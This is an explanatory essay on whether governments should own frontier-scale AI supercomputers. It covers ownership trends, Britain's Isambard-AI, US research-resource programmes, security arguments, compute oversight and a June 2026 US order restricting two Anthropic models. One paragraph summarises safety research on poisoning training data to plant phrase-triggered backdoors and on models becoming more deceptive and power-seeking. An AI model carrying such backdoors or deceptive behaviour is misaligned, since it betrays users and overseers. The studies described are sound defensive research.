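# Should governments own frontier-scale AI supercomputers?

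## How AI supercomputers moved from public to private owners

An AI supercomputer is a large set of AI chips on one site, linked so that they can train large AI models. AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Most come from the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. In 2019 governments owned the most powerful AI supercomputers and used them mainly for science, but companies now own the most powerful ones and use them to build and run commercial AI systems. Several governments have responded by funding computing capacity, or compute. Whether they should also own machines as large as the companies' depends on what ownership would give them that renting, subsidising or regulating could not.

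A frontier-scale supercomputer is large enough to train a model that competes with the most advanced of its time, and the size required has grown quickly. Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019, with 27,648 chips and a power requirement of 13 megawatts. The research group Epoch AI now tracks the largest sites through satellite images, building permits and company statements. In November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. The computing equipment there can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts used by the city of San Diego.

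Researchers often express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Summit's capacity is about 3,500 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the largest training run two years ahead could use around 2.5 million if past growth continued. A government that wants a frontier-scale machine therefore has to order one well beyond the frontier at the time it signs the contract, because the frontier will have advanced by the time the machine starts up.

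### Ownership, access and control

Companies often use AI supercomputers that other companies own. Amazon owns New Carlisle, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic also agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by its competitor xAI. There can also be several companies between the owner and the user. Under a plan that Epoch AI recorded for part of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle would lease the machine and pass it on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI.

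Ownership gives only partial control over a supercomputer. The owner normally decides who gets time on it and for what purpose, but a government can restrict the use of machines it does not own, and a foreign supplier can refuse to sell more chips to a government that owns its machines. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, a 2026 paper on national AI infrastructure, argues that where data is located, or the policy that covers it, can make a country appear to have more control than it does. Sovereign compute is capacity that a state can rely on even if a foreign company or government withdraws its own. Few countries could meet that standard just by buying a machine, because they would still import the chips.

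A state can own and run a machine itself, as the US Department of Energy does at its national laboratories. A government body or public university then owns the machine and decides who uses it. The state can also buy access time, which is the right to use a stated share of a machine that someone else may own. If it commits to the purchase before construction, and the builder uses that commitment to raise the rest of the money, the state is an anchor customer. The state can also subsidize users by paying part of what researchers or young companies spend on rented chips. It then chooses who benefits but has no say over the machine. Shares in a company that owns machines give the state a vote and perhaps a dividend, but no computing time unless a contract provides it. A reporting duty costs the state least. The government learns how much capacity exists, while the owner keeps the machine and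 all the time on it.

Nationalisation, in which the state takes over existing private companies or their machines, also ends in public ownership, but it raises different legal and political problems from building a new machine.

Actual programmes mix these forms, which makes them hard to count. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes the IndiaAI Mission, worth roughly $1.14 billion, as combining state-backed investment in national compute with AI tools from private firms. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the government-backed AI projects listed in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, but that category includes data centres, supercomputers, chip clusters and access programmes. All of this may be public compute, meaning capacity that a government provides for public purposes, but much of it is not publicly owned.

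### The 2025 count of machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest public record of who has owned these machines since 2019. The Top500, the long-standing ranking of supercomputers, is poorly suited to tracking them because entry is voluntary and its test uses high-precision arithmetic that AI training does not need. Cloud companies have little reason to tie up a valuable machine to run the test.

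The team searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in every twelve-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, and added searches for individual countries. They used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, then checked the resulting 2,500 or so candidates by hand. They also drew on the Top500, Epoch AI's records of notable AI models, and searches by two Chinese-language analysts. In total, they found 501 machines from 2019 onwards and 225 older ones. To calculate ownership shares, they excluded planned machines, likely duplicates, doubtful reports and sites that might not be a single cluster, which left 470.

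To qualify, a machine had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to AI training, and, when it started up, have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. This threshold rises as the leading machine gets faster. By March 2025 a new machine needed about 2,000 H100-equivalents, whereas fewer than 1,000 had been enough until August 2024. A machine as fast as Summit, the leading AI supercomputer in 2019, would have been near the cut-off by March 2025.

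Pilz and colleagues classified AI supercomputers as private, public or mixed. A machine was private if a company owned it and public if a government body or university did. It was mixed if it had owners from both sectors, or if it was a private project that got more than 25% of its funding from a government. Who used a machine did not affect its class, so a company's machine that a ministry rented in full would count as private.

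By these definitions, companies held a little under 40% of total performance in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the mixed class held the remaining 5% or so in 2025. These are shares of computing speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the number format that allows most of the machines to be compared. The private share in 2025 is closer to 85% if each machine is measured in its fastest format.

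A company took the lead between mid-2023 and mid-2024. In the table below, the rows up to 2025 come from the same study. The last row comes from Epoch AI's later tracking of data centres and uses 8-bit speed, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Date | Largest known machine | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3,500 |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state | 6,000 |
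| June 2023 | Frontier | US government | 14,600 |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,600 |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

Summit could perform 3.46 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and Colossus 1.98 × 10²⁰, about 57 times as many. (A footnote in the study gives Summit ten times that speed, which cannot be right, since the text beside it also has Colossus more than 50 times faster.)

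Public machines did not shrink in these years. The leading ones grew 1.9-fold a year, which compounds to about 47-fold over six years. Leading private machines grew 2.7-fold a year, or about 390-fold. The ratio between them therefore widened by

(2.7 / 1.9)⁶ ≈ 8.2

or about eightfold. That figure is soft. The 90% intervals run from 2.5 to 2.9 for private machines and from 1.6 to 2.2 for public ones, and if one pairs the slowest private growth with the fastest public growth, the gap only doubles. Nor does an eightfold widening mean that governments ended up eight times behind, because they started ahead. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

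### How well the finding holds up

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20% of the capacity that fits their definition, and their coverage varies by company. They found about 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of the chips that Google makes for itself, and none of Apple's, so one large addition could shift the shares noticeably.

But the missing machines are mostly private, because governments tend to announce their supercomputers while companies often keep theirs quiet so as not to inform competitors. Better coverage would therefore probably raise the private share. Suppose, as a limiting case, that the team had found every public machine in the world and that their list held 15% of all capacity. Public machines make up 15% of the list, so they would then make up little more than 2% of the real total. The true figure is presumably higher, not least because China stopped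 submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022 and some of its state-owned capacity may be missing from the list. Still, hidden public machines would have to be very large to reverse the trend. The team calls the shift "a large and robust effect across our entire dataset", but declines to compare individual companies or chip types, where the gaps could mislead. That caution seems right, since the data are good enough to show the direction of the shift but not the exact percentages.

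The ownership shares also don't directly measure how much computing public bodies can use, because both public and private owners let others use their machines. Researchers and public bodies can rent private machines through cloud companies, though academics can rarely afford more than a few thousand chips. Private companies can also use public machines. The French company Mistral probably trained its Mistral Large model on Leonardo, a publicly owned supercomputer in Italy.

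Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to a change in what the machines were used for. Summit and its contemporaries served many branches of science, on budgets that rose slowly. Then products such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot showed that large models could make money. Investment paid for bigger machines, which produced better models, which attracted users and more investment. Companies also needed many machines to serve those users, whereas governments usually build a few for research. The timing fits this explanation, although it can't be tested from a list of machines. The private sector's 80% share overstates its lead in training, because part of that computing power is used to serve customers. The comparison between El Capitan and Colossus is a better guide to who can train a frontier model.

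### Who holds the chips now

Epoch AI has since estimated ownership by counting chips sold instead of machines found. It uses chip makers' revenue to estimate how many chips they delivered, then divides these among buyers using company accounts and analysts' estimates. This avoids the bias towards owners who publicise their machines. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres worldwide, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and that of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. In the 2025 study, 15% of the capacity was in China. The two figures measure different things, the nationality of buyers and the location of machines, but the gap between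 them is still a reason to treat both as approximate.

Epoch AI's chip count gives no separate figure for governments. It puts the US national laboratories in a residual group with smaller cloud companies and firms that buy chips for their own use. Anything governments and universities own is part of the 29% that the hyperscalers do not hold, which also includes many companies' chips. Projects that governments outside the United States support in the national interest made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Judging by its capacity relative to Colossus, El Capitan has about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of 1% of the world total.

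The private owners of AI supercomputers are not always the companies that build the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. The estimates have wide ranges, and those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap. Together they total about 6.1 million, out of a worldwide working capacity that Epoch AI puts at 12 to 16 million. Most AI compute therefore probably went elsewhere, for instance to the systems that select posts and advertisements on social media, to smaller developers and to other cloud customers.

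OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Both reached the frontier by renting, which weakens any argument that a government must own a supercomputer to train a frontier model. OpenAI also used about half of its 2025 capacity for research and training and the rest to serve users, so a government that only wanted to train models would not have to match OpenAI's total. Renting may get harder, however. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total tripled, their combined share would double in two and a half years.

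The largest AI data centres have grown faster since the 2025 study. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and companies have owned every record-holder. The second and third largest sites in November 2026, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, are also private. This newer tracking is much more complete than the old dataset. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026 (range 30 to 79%). Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses a site, because the rental contracts are secret.

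Governments are now getting involved again, though mostly as partners. The planned machines that Epoch AI lists as having mixed public and private ownership include a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and American companies will help operate, and a one-gigawatt campus in France with French and Emirati money. CNAS counted more new government-backed infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

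## Publicly owned machines for researchers and public services

The most common argument for a new public machine is that academics lack access to enough computing capacity. Companies own the largest machines, and renting thousands of chips for months usually costs more than a university can pay. Researchers call this gap between companies and academics the compute divide. Because of it, academics give up research that needs that many chips, and fewer people outside the companies can check what the companies build. A public machine is supposed to reverse both effects.

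The evidence is good for some of these steps and thin for others. Nobody seriously disputes that companies own most of the capacity. Renting it can also cost far more than an ordinary research grant. The largest award in Britain's 2026 open call is 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 160 chips running for a year, which would cost £2.8 million at an assumed price of £2 per chip-hour.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, a 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that purely academic teams had become rarer in the fields that need the most computing, especially work on large general-purpose models, and that academics increasingly built on models companies had already trained and released. But companies also pay higher salaries and hold more data, so a shortage of chips may be only part of the cause. A reasonable inference is that this shift has reduced outside scrutiny of companies'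 models. The best evidence on whether a public machine helps comes from one that is already running.

### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is Britain's most powerful supercomputer. The government paid £225 million for it, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. It contains 5,448 Nvidia chips and went from concept to operation in under two years, according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The full machine opened in mid-2025. It ranked 11th in the Top500 that November and 15th a year later.

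The university runs the machine but controls little of its computing time. Williams (2025) reports in *The Isambards* that the university's own share is 5% and that the science ministry allocates most of the rest. *AI open access call* (2026) sets out the procedure for a round that closed in July. Each applicant reviews up to five other proposals, and the reviews sort the proposals into three tiers. If there isn't enough computing time for all the good proposals, a partial lottery chooses among them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's research funding agency, makes the final decision together with the ministry. They can also pause anyone's work for an urgent national need.

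Companies face an extra condition because free computing time counts as a subsidy. A small firm can receive time worth at most 70% of a project's eligible costs for industrial research, or 45% for development work closer to a product, and has to cover the rest itself.

Awards differ greatly in size. The table lists the limits from the call, from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, and from the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, which describes awards to start-ups backed by a state venture fund. The last column converts each figure into time on the whole machine.

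| Award | Maximum chip-hours | Equivalent time on all 5,448 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for new users | 10,000 | 2 hours |
| Rapid access, for smaller firms | 20,000 | 4 hours |
| Company in the Sovereign AI fund | 1,000,000 | 8 days |
| Open access project | 1,400,000 | 11 days |
| All open access projects in the 2026 round | 8,000,000 | 61 days |

About three quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and the machine runs at more than 90% of capacity. These figures come from *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column based partly on an interview with Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs the machine. The column also reports a May 2026 survey in which 87% of users were doing work they could not have done without the free access. The university's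 anniversary pages confirm the cost and the number of chips, and add that the machine served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. They don't give the survey result, the rate of use or how the machine's time is divided.

The 87% is some evidence that researchers lacked computing time before, but not very strong evidence, because the users had an interest in keeping a free service and the survey left out people whose applications had failed. It also can't show that the machine had to be public, since researchers with the same number of hours on rented chips could presumably have given the same answer.

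Demand is high, though accounts differ on when it exceeded the machine's capacity. The university's pages describe every call as oversubscribed. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics found capacity sufficient during the early period it studied. Capacity was starting to come under pressure as more start-ups received time. Oversubscription is weak evidence of need when access is free. McIntosh-Smith told Olson that charging a fee would push out some socially valuable projects. That is probably true, but without a fee, reviewers have to ration time instead.

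The same evaluation covered 414 projects from 43 universities. Around two fifths of users said the access had led to a new innovation, product or service. A companion report estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending, but that is an average across Britain's broader investments in AI compute, so a government can't tell from it whether to own or rent its next machine.

### What a machine of this size can do

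Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a single site in Tennessee, about 40 times as many as Isambard-AI contains. Even so, Isambard-AI could train a large model. Each of its chips can perform at most about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the whole machine could therefore perform

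5,448 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Isambard-AI could come close to training a model on that scale in three months if nobody else used it. But the rules for sharing the machine limit individual projects to much less. The largest open access award allows about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the GPT-4 figure and about six times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

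The most ambitious project in the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* is Pleiades 2, a model that the British company Prima Mente built for studying Alzheimer's disease. It has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the company used an award of one million chip-hours to train it on 80 trillion tokens, or small units of data. These figures need some explanation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or 4.8 × 10²⁵ in total, which is more than 13 times what the chips could do in a million hours even at their full 16-bit speed. The model may use only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do, or the training may have taken more chip-hours than the award provided.

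Other projects are much smaller. A team at University College London has used more than half a million chip-hours to build language models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic, Cornish and other languages of the British Isles. Researchers at Manchester and UCL used 50,000 chip-hours on more than 600 financial forecasting models. Another Manchester team needed only eight chips for two days to adapt Earth-2, an AI weather and climate model that covers Europe, to map British air pollution in finer detail. That is 384 chip-hours, which would cost less than £800 at the assumed rental price, so the project had little need for a national supercomputer.

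Two safety studies best support the claim that public machines restore scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study "poisoning", the planting of harmful documents in a model's training data. They found that about 250 documents could install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase, almost regardless of the model's size. Geodesic Research, working with the AI Security Institute, trained models on invented stories and articles about AI. Material that showed AI behaving badly made the models more deceptive and power-seeking. Positive examples had the opposite effect, even when they made up only 0.1% of the data.

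Both teams had to train models from scratch, which outsiders can't do with a company's finished product. But the largest model in the poisoning study had 13 billion parameters, well below frontier scale, and one of the partners was a frontier developer. Computing time also doesn't give researchers access to the internals of a closed commercial model. The company has to grant that access, or a law has to require it.

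Public services benefit mainly through research on sensitive records. King's College London trained a system for cancer diagnosis on patient data that never left the country, and Prima Mente is working with 20 National Health Service trusts. A contract with a private data centre in Britain could also keep data in the country, so this supports secure domestic computing more than public ownership. Cosine, a start-up, also gets time on Isambard-AI. British banks could run Cosine's model on their own servers if they lost access to American models, as foreign users of two Anthropic models briefly did in June 2026. Cosine plans to offer the model to businesses, so public computing time is helping to make a private product.

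### Britain's plan to expand

Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a programme the government has promised to expand at least twentyfold by 2030. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2026), put the total commitment to public compute at more than £2 billion, including over £1 billion for the expansion and up to £750 million for a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The Labour government and its predecessor had long argued about funding for the Edinburgh machine.

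Twenty times Isambard-AI's capacity would require about 109,000 of the same chips, half the number that Anthropic can already use in Tennessee. The plan would give British researchers far more computing power than they have now, but it would not put Britain at the frontier in 2030.

The University of Cambridge has launched one part of the expansion, a publicly funded machine called Zenith that it built with the American companies AMD and Dell. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) describes the next machine, a £750 million system, separate from the one in Edinburgh, that would start work in early 2028 and be complete in the 2029/30 financial year. It would then need 20 to 30 megawatts, at most about 3% of what the computing equipment at New Carlisle can draw today. In July 2026 the department was still looking for a host organisation, which will run the site while the government keeps control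 of who may use the machine.

That month the government also broke up DSIT, according to the *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). The programme, which is meant to run until 2030, has already changed ministries, and its allocation rules now name the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) had reported a new compute strategy only in June.

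The programme has also begun to buy time on commercial machines. *Cloud access call* (2026) describes a pilot that would give about 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 each in credit with commercial cloud providers. At £2 per chip-hour, the full credit would buy 200,000 chip-hours, a seventh of the largest open access award on Isambard-AI. The ministry planned to survey successful and unsuccessful applicants, which could eventually help compare owned and rented capacity.

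Estimates of how much advanced compute Britain needs are of limited use. Salmon, citing the consultancy Technopolis, reports that national facilities meet about 15% of the country's demand and just under a third of academic use. The survey behind these figures probably over-represents people who already use national facilities. Technopolis also puts current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. This is hard to believe, because it would require around four million H100 chips running continuously, about a quarter of Stanford HAI's figure for the entire world. Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million chip-hours a year, little more than 0.1% of the lower estimate.

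### The US National AI Research Resource

In 2020 Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who then led Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called for a national research cloud, a broader project than a single machine. Other universities joined the campaign, and Congress responded by passing a law that set up a task force. The task force's final report, in January 2023, proposed a National AI Research Resource that would combine computing, data, software and training from public and commercial providers.

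The task force put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this would go to the resources, at $750 million every two years. Running the service would cost another $55 to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation about $5 million. The government would pay for the system but would not necessarily own the machines.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, opened a much smaller pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies, companies and non-profit organisations. Public contributions included time on Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, and on university machines that the NSF had paid for. Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia $30 million in computing and other support.

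The public share of these contributions is unclear because the companies valued theirs in dollars at their own prices, while the public laboratories offered hours on machines of very different ages. An hour on one of Summit's old chips is worth only a fraction of an hour on a new one. The public machines also had other users, so counting their full capacity would exaggerate what the pilot received. The pilot relied on both company and public contributions, and it mainly distributed access to machines that already existed.

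In September 2026 the NSF launched an operations centre for AI research. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, describes it as a way to expand access to computing power and other resources. The centre could turn a pilot into a lasting service, but how much of the capacity is public will depend on who pays for the machines and who keeps them.

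### Public money and private suppliers

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the American plan before the pilot began. In a joint response to the task force in 2021, AI Now and the research institute Data & Society argued that a resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the companies it was supposed to counterbalance, because public money would go to them and researchers would come to depend on their tools. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, argued that year in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that academics who need a company's infrastructure are badly placed to criticise the company.

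This applies most clearly to cloud credits, whether a government buys them or a company donates them. Donated credits cost the taxpayer nothing at first, but when they run out, users have software and habits that suit one supplier and need a grant to continue. The government also hasn't acquired a machine.

A government that owns its supercomputer doesn't need to rent one from a cloud company, but it still has to buy the chips. McIntosh-Smith values Isambard-AI's chips at around £25,000 each, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. If the centre paid about that much, the chips would account for about £136 million, or 60% of the project's total cost. The purchase strengthened Nvidia, though the state can also give time on the machine to Nvidia's critics. Britain is now trying to spread its spending more widely. Of the £750 million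 for its next system, it has set aside £400 million for novel and specialised hardware, although some of that could still go to large foreign suppliers.

Supporters of "Public AI" share much of AI Now's diagnosis but want governments to build more. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that promotes the idea, argues that regulation can slow companies down but can't steer the technology towards what the public wants. It asks for systems that everyone can use free or at cost, that the public ultimately controls, and whose products stay public permanently. Because chips alone would not meet that standard, the network wants public investment at every layer, including data and models. It also wants a public option, meaning a good and cheap public service that people can choose over a private one. That choice is supposed to pressure private providers to treat their users fairly.

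Switzerland has come closest to showing that this can work. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters that they had trained on a public machine, along with its training code and details of its data. By the same rule of thumb as before, training it on 15 trillion tokens required about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to about five weeks on all of Isambard-AI. A public body can evidently make a useful open model without a frontier-scale machine, but the network provides no direct evidence that such a model would restrain the leading companies' prices or behaviour.

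Isambard-AI only partly meets the network's aims for a public option. It has about 35 staff and is preparing a service that will run models for users as well as train them. Some teams, including the Manchester and UCL forecasting group, publish what they make. But the four criteria for an open access award do not include a commitment to release the resulting model. A government that wanted public models as well as public computing time could easily add that criterion, although some companies would then stay away.

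Canada's 2024 compute strategy offered up to C$1 billion for public machines, up to C$700 million to encourage private data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing time.

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology runs ABCI 3.0, which opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia chips, slightly more than Isambard-AI. Companies can use it too. Users pay for their time, so Japan relies less on reviewers to ration access.

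*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI, proposed a global fund for countries that can't afford such machines. Governments and companies would contribute money or resources, and developing countries would get computing time, data and training. These countries would still be using machines that others own, and if companies donated computing time, AI Now's objection would apply to the fund too.

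## Arguments over state control of the most powerful machines

Much academic research needs far less than a frontier-scale machine, so a government needs other reasons to own one. It might want to prevent the theft of dangerous models, oversee work that companies now do in private, or protect the country against losing access to foreign AI. For each aim, it could first try a measure short of ownership, such as a security rule, an inspection or a contract.

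### Security and safety

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), which he thought could decide a war. *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, is mainly a forecast, but he also argues there that the alternatives to a government project are worse.

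Aschenbrenner's main worry is theft, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. He thinks a private company probably can't protect the weights against an all-out Chinese espionage effort, because that would take intensive vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres. He also objects to a chief executive commanding what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence, because elected governments control the armed forces. Finally, he argues that a single project with a clear lead could delay a training run if safety tests gave unclear results, whereas competing companies might continue for fear of falling behind.

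The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal that November. In *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Martina and Tong (2024) reported in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but offered no specific investment plan.

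Neither proposal requires the government to own the machines. Aschenbrenner says that his project need not be literal nationalisation, and compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He imagines a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI developers and the state. The government might not need the companies' consent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the government used these powers fully, it might give one project so many of the chips that nobody else could train a frontier model.

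Pooling would also speed up development. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, instead of around 2030. That is about 15,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. Putting existing compute under one organisation would alone bring progress forward by about a year. This gain comes from using the machines together, so a government could achieve it through long leases instead of buying them.

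Aschenbrenner argues that extra speed creates a lead the project can use for safety work, but a rival government may see only the lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that China would respond if the United States pursued a decisive advantage. It could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, attack the data centres. It would have little trouble finding them, since Epoch AI already tracks private sites by satellite.

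It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, compares one project with several. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect, though not necessarily fewer components, and it might attract larger attacks sooner. It would have more money for security, but the government could give several companies the same help. Western developers would race each other less, while the effect on the race with China could go either way. The clearest effect is that power would become more concentrated, because the project would have no Western rival and would be closer to the US government. Hadshar and Davidson find the overall balance very unclear, but tentatively conclude that centralising would be bad because of this concentration of power.

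Aschenbrenner replies that courts, constitutions and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. This is a fair argument against leaving everything to the companies, but it doesn't show that those restraints would work on a fast-moving secret project.

If the government built one frontier-scale machine and left the private ones running, spies could still steal models from the companies, and the companies could still race. The security benefits depend on the state controlling the whole frontier, or at least imposing the same protections on everyone who works there. The state could impose those protections without owning the machines. Defence contractors already do classified work on their own premises under government security rules, and the state could extend similar rules to AI developers. Such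 rules would address Aschenbrenner's worry about theft better than his worry about command, because chief executives would remain in charge.

### Oversight

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the case for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Running many of them together requires a site with an electricity supply that is hard to hide. A government can therefore detect compute, count it and withhold it from people who break the rules.

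A government that owns a supercomputer knows how many chips it has, can require users to explain what they are running, and can stop a job. But owning one machine doesn't let the government learn anything about machines owned by others. Companies held about 80% of known AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025, so even with a new public machine, regulators would not see most of the activity that worries them.

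A reporting duty provides less detail but covers many more machines. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report their AI supercomputers, and the United States briefly had such a rule. An executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus would have been at about twice the cluster threshold and Isambard-AI at about a twentieth of it, so a rule of this kind can cover frontier machines without burdening universities.

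Mandatory reporting would fill gaps in what outsiders can find out. Epoch AI tracks only about half of the world's working AI compute and often can't establish who is using a site. A law could require each owner to report its chip count, main tenants and expansion plans. Officials could check these reports against chip sales, grid connections and satellite images. A company could still misreport, but it would struggle to hide a site that draws as much power as a city.

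Knowing where the chips are doesn't show regulators what a model can do. If they learn that 100,000 chips ran for three months, they still can't tell whether the resulting model deceives its users or helps them break into computer systems. To find that out, officials need the right to test the model, and perhaps to inspect the training records, as well as legal authority to act on what they find. A reporting duty also wouldn't provide computing time, so government scientists who want to train their own test models would still have to buy time or own a machine. The duty wouldn't apply in other countries unless they agreed to the same rule.

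A government could fill most of these gaps with powers to test, inspect and prohibit. But regulation would not easily let it decide what a frontier machine should work on. If it wants several months of frontier-scale computing for a safety project that no company would choose, it needs time on a machine. It might buy that time under a contract, if an owner is willing to sell.

### The June 2026 restriction

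The United States soon showed how much a government can control without owning the model or the machine. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. A US official confirmed the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

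Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that could let users find flaws in software. It replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

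The Commerce Department's order had a strong effect but a weaker legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the order as unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. A clear statute would provide that power more directly than a public supercomputer would.

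Foreign governments had no say in the decision that cut their citizens and companies off from two leading models overnight. A country with its own model on its own machine could at least keep using it, which is the main argument for public ownership outside the United States.

### A "CERN for AI"

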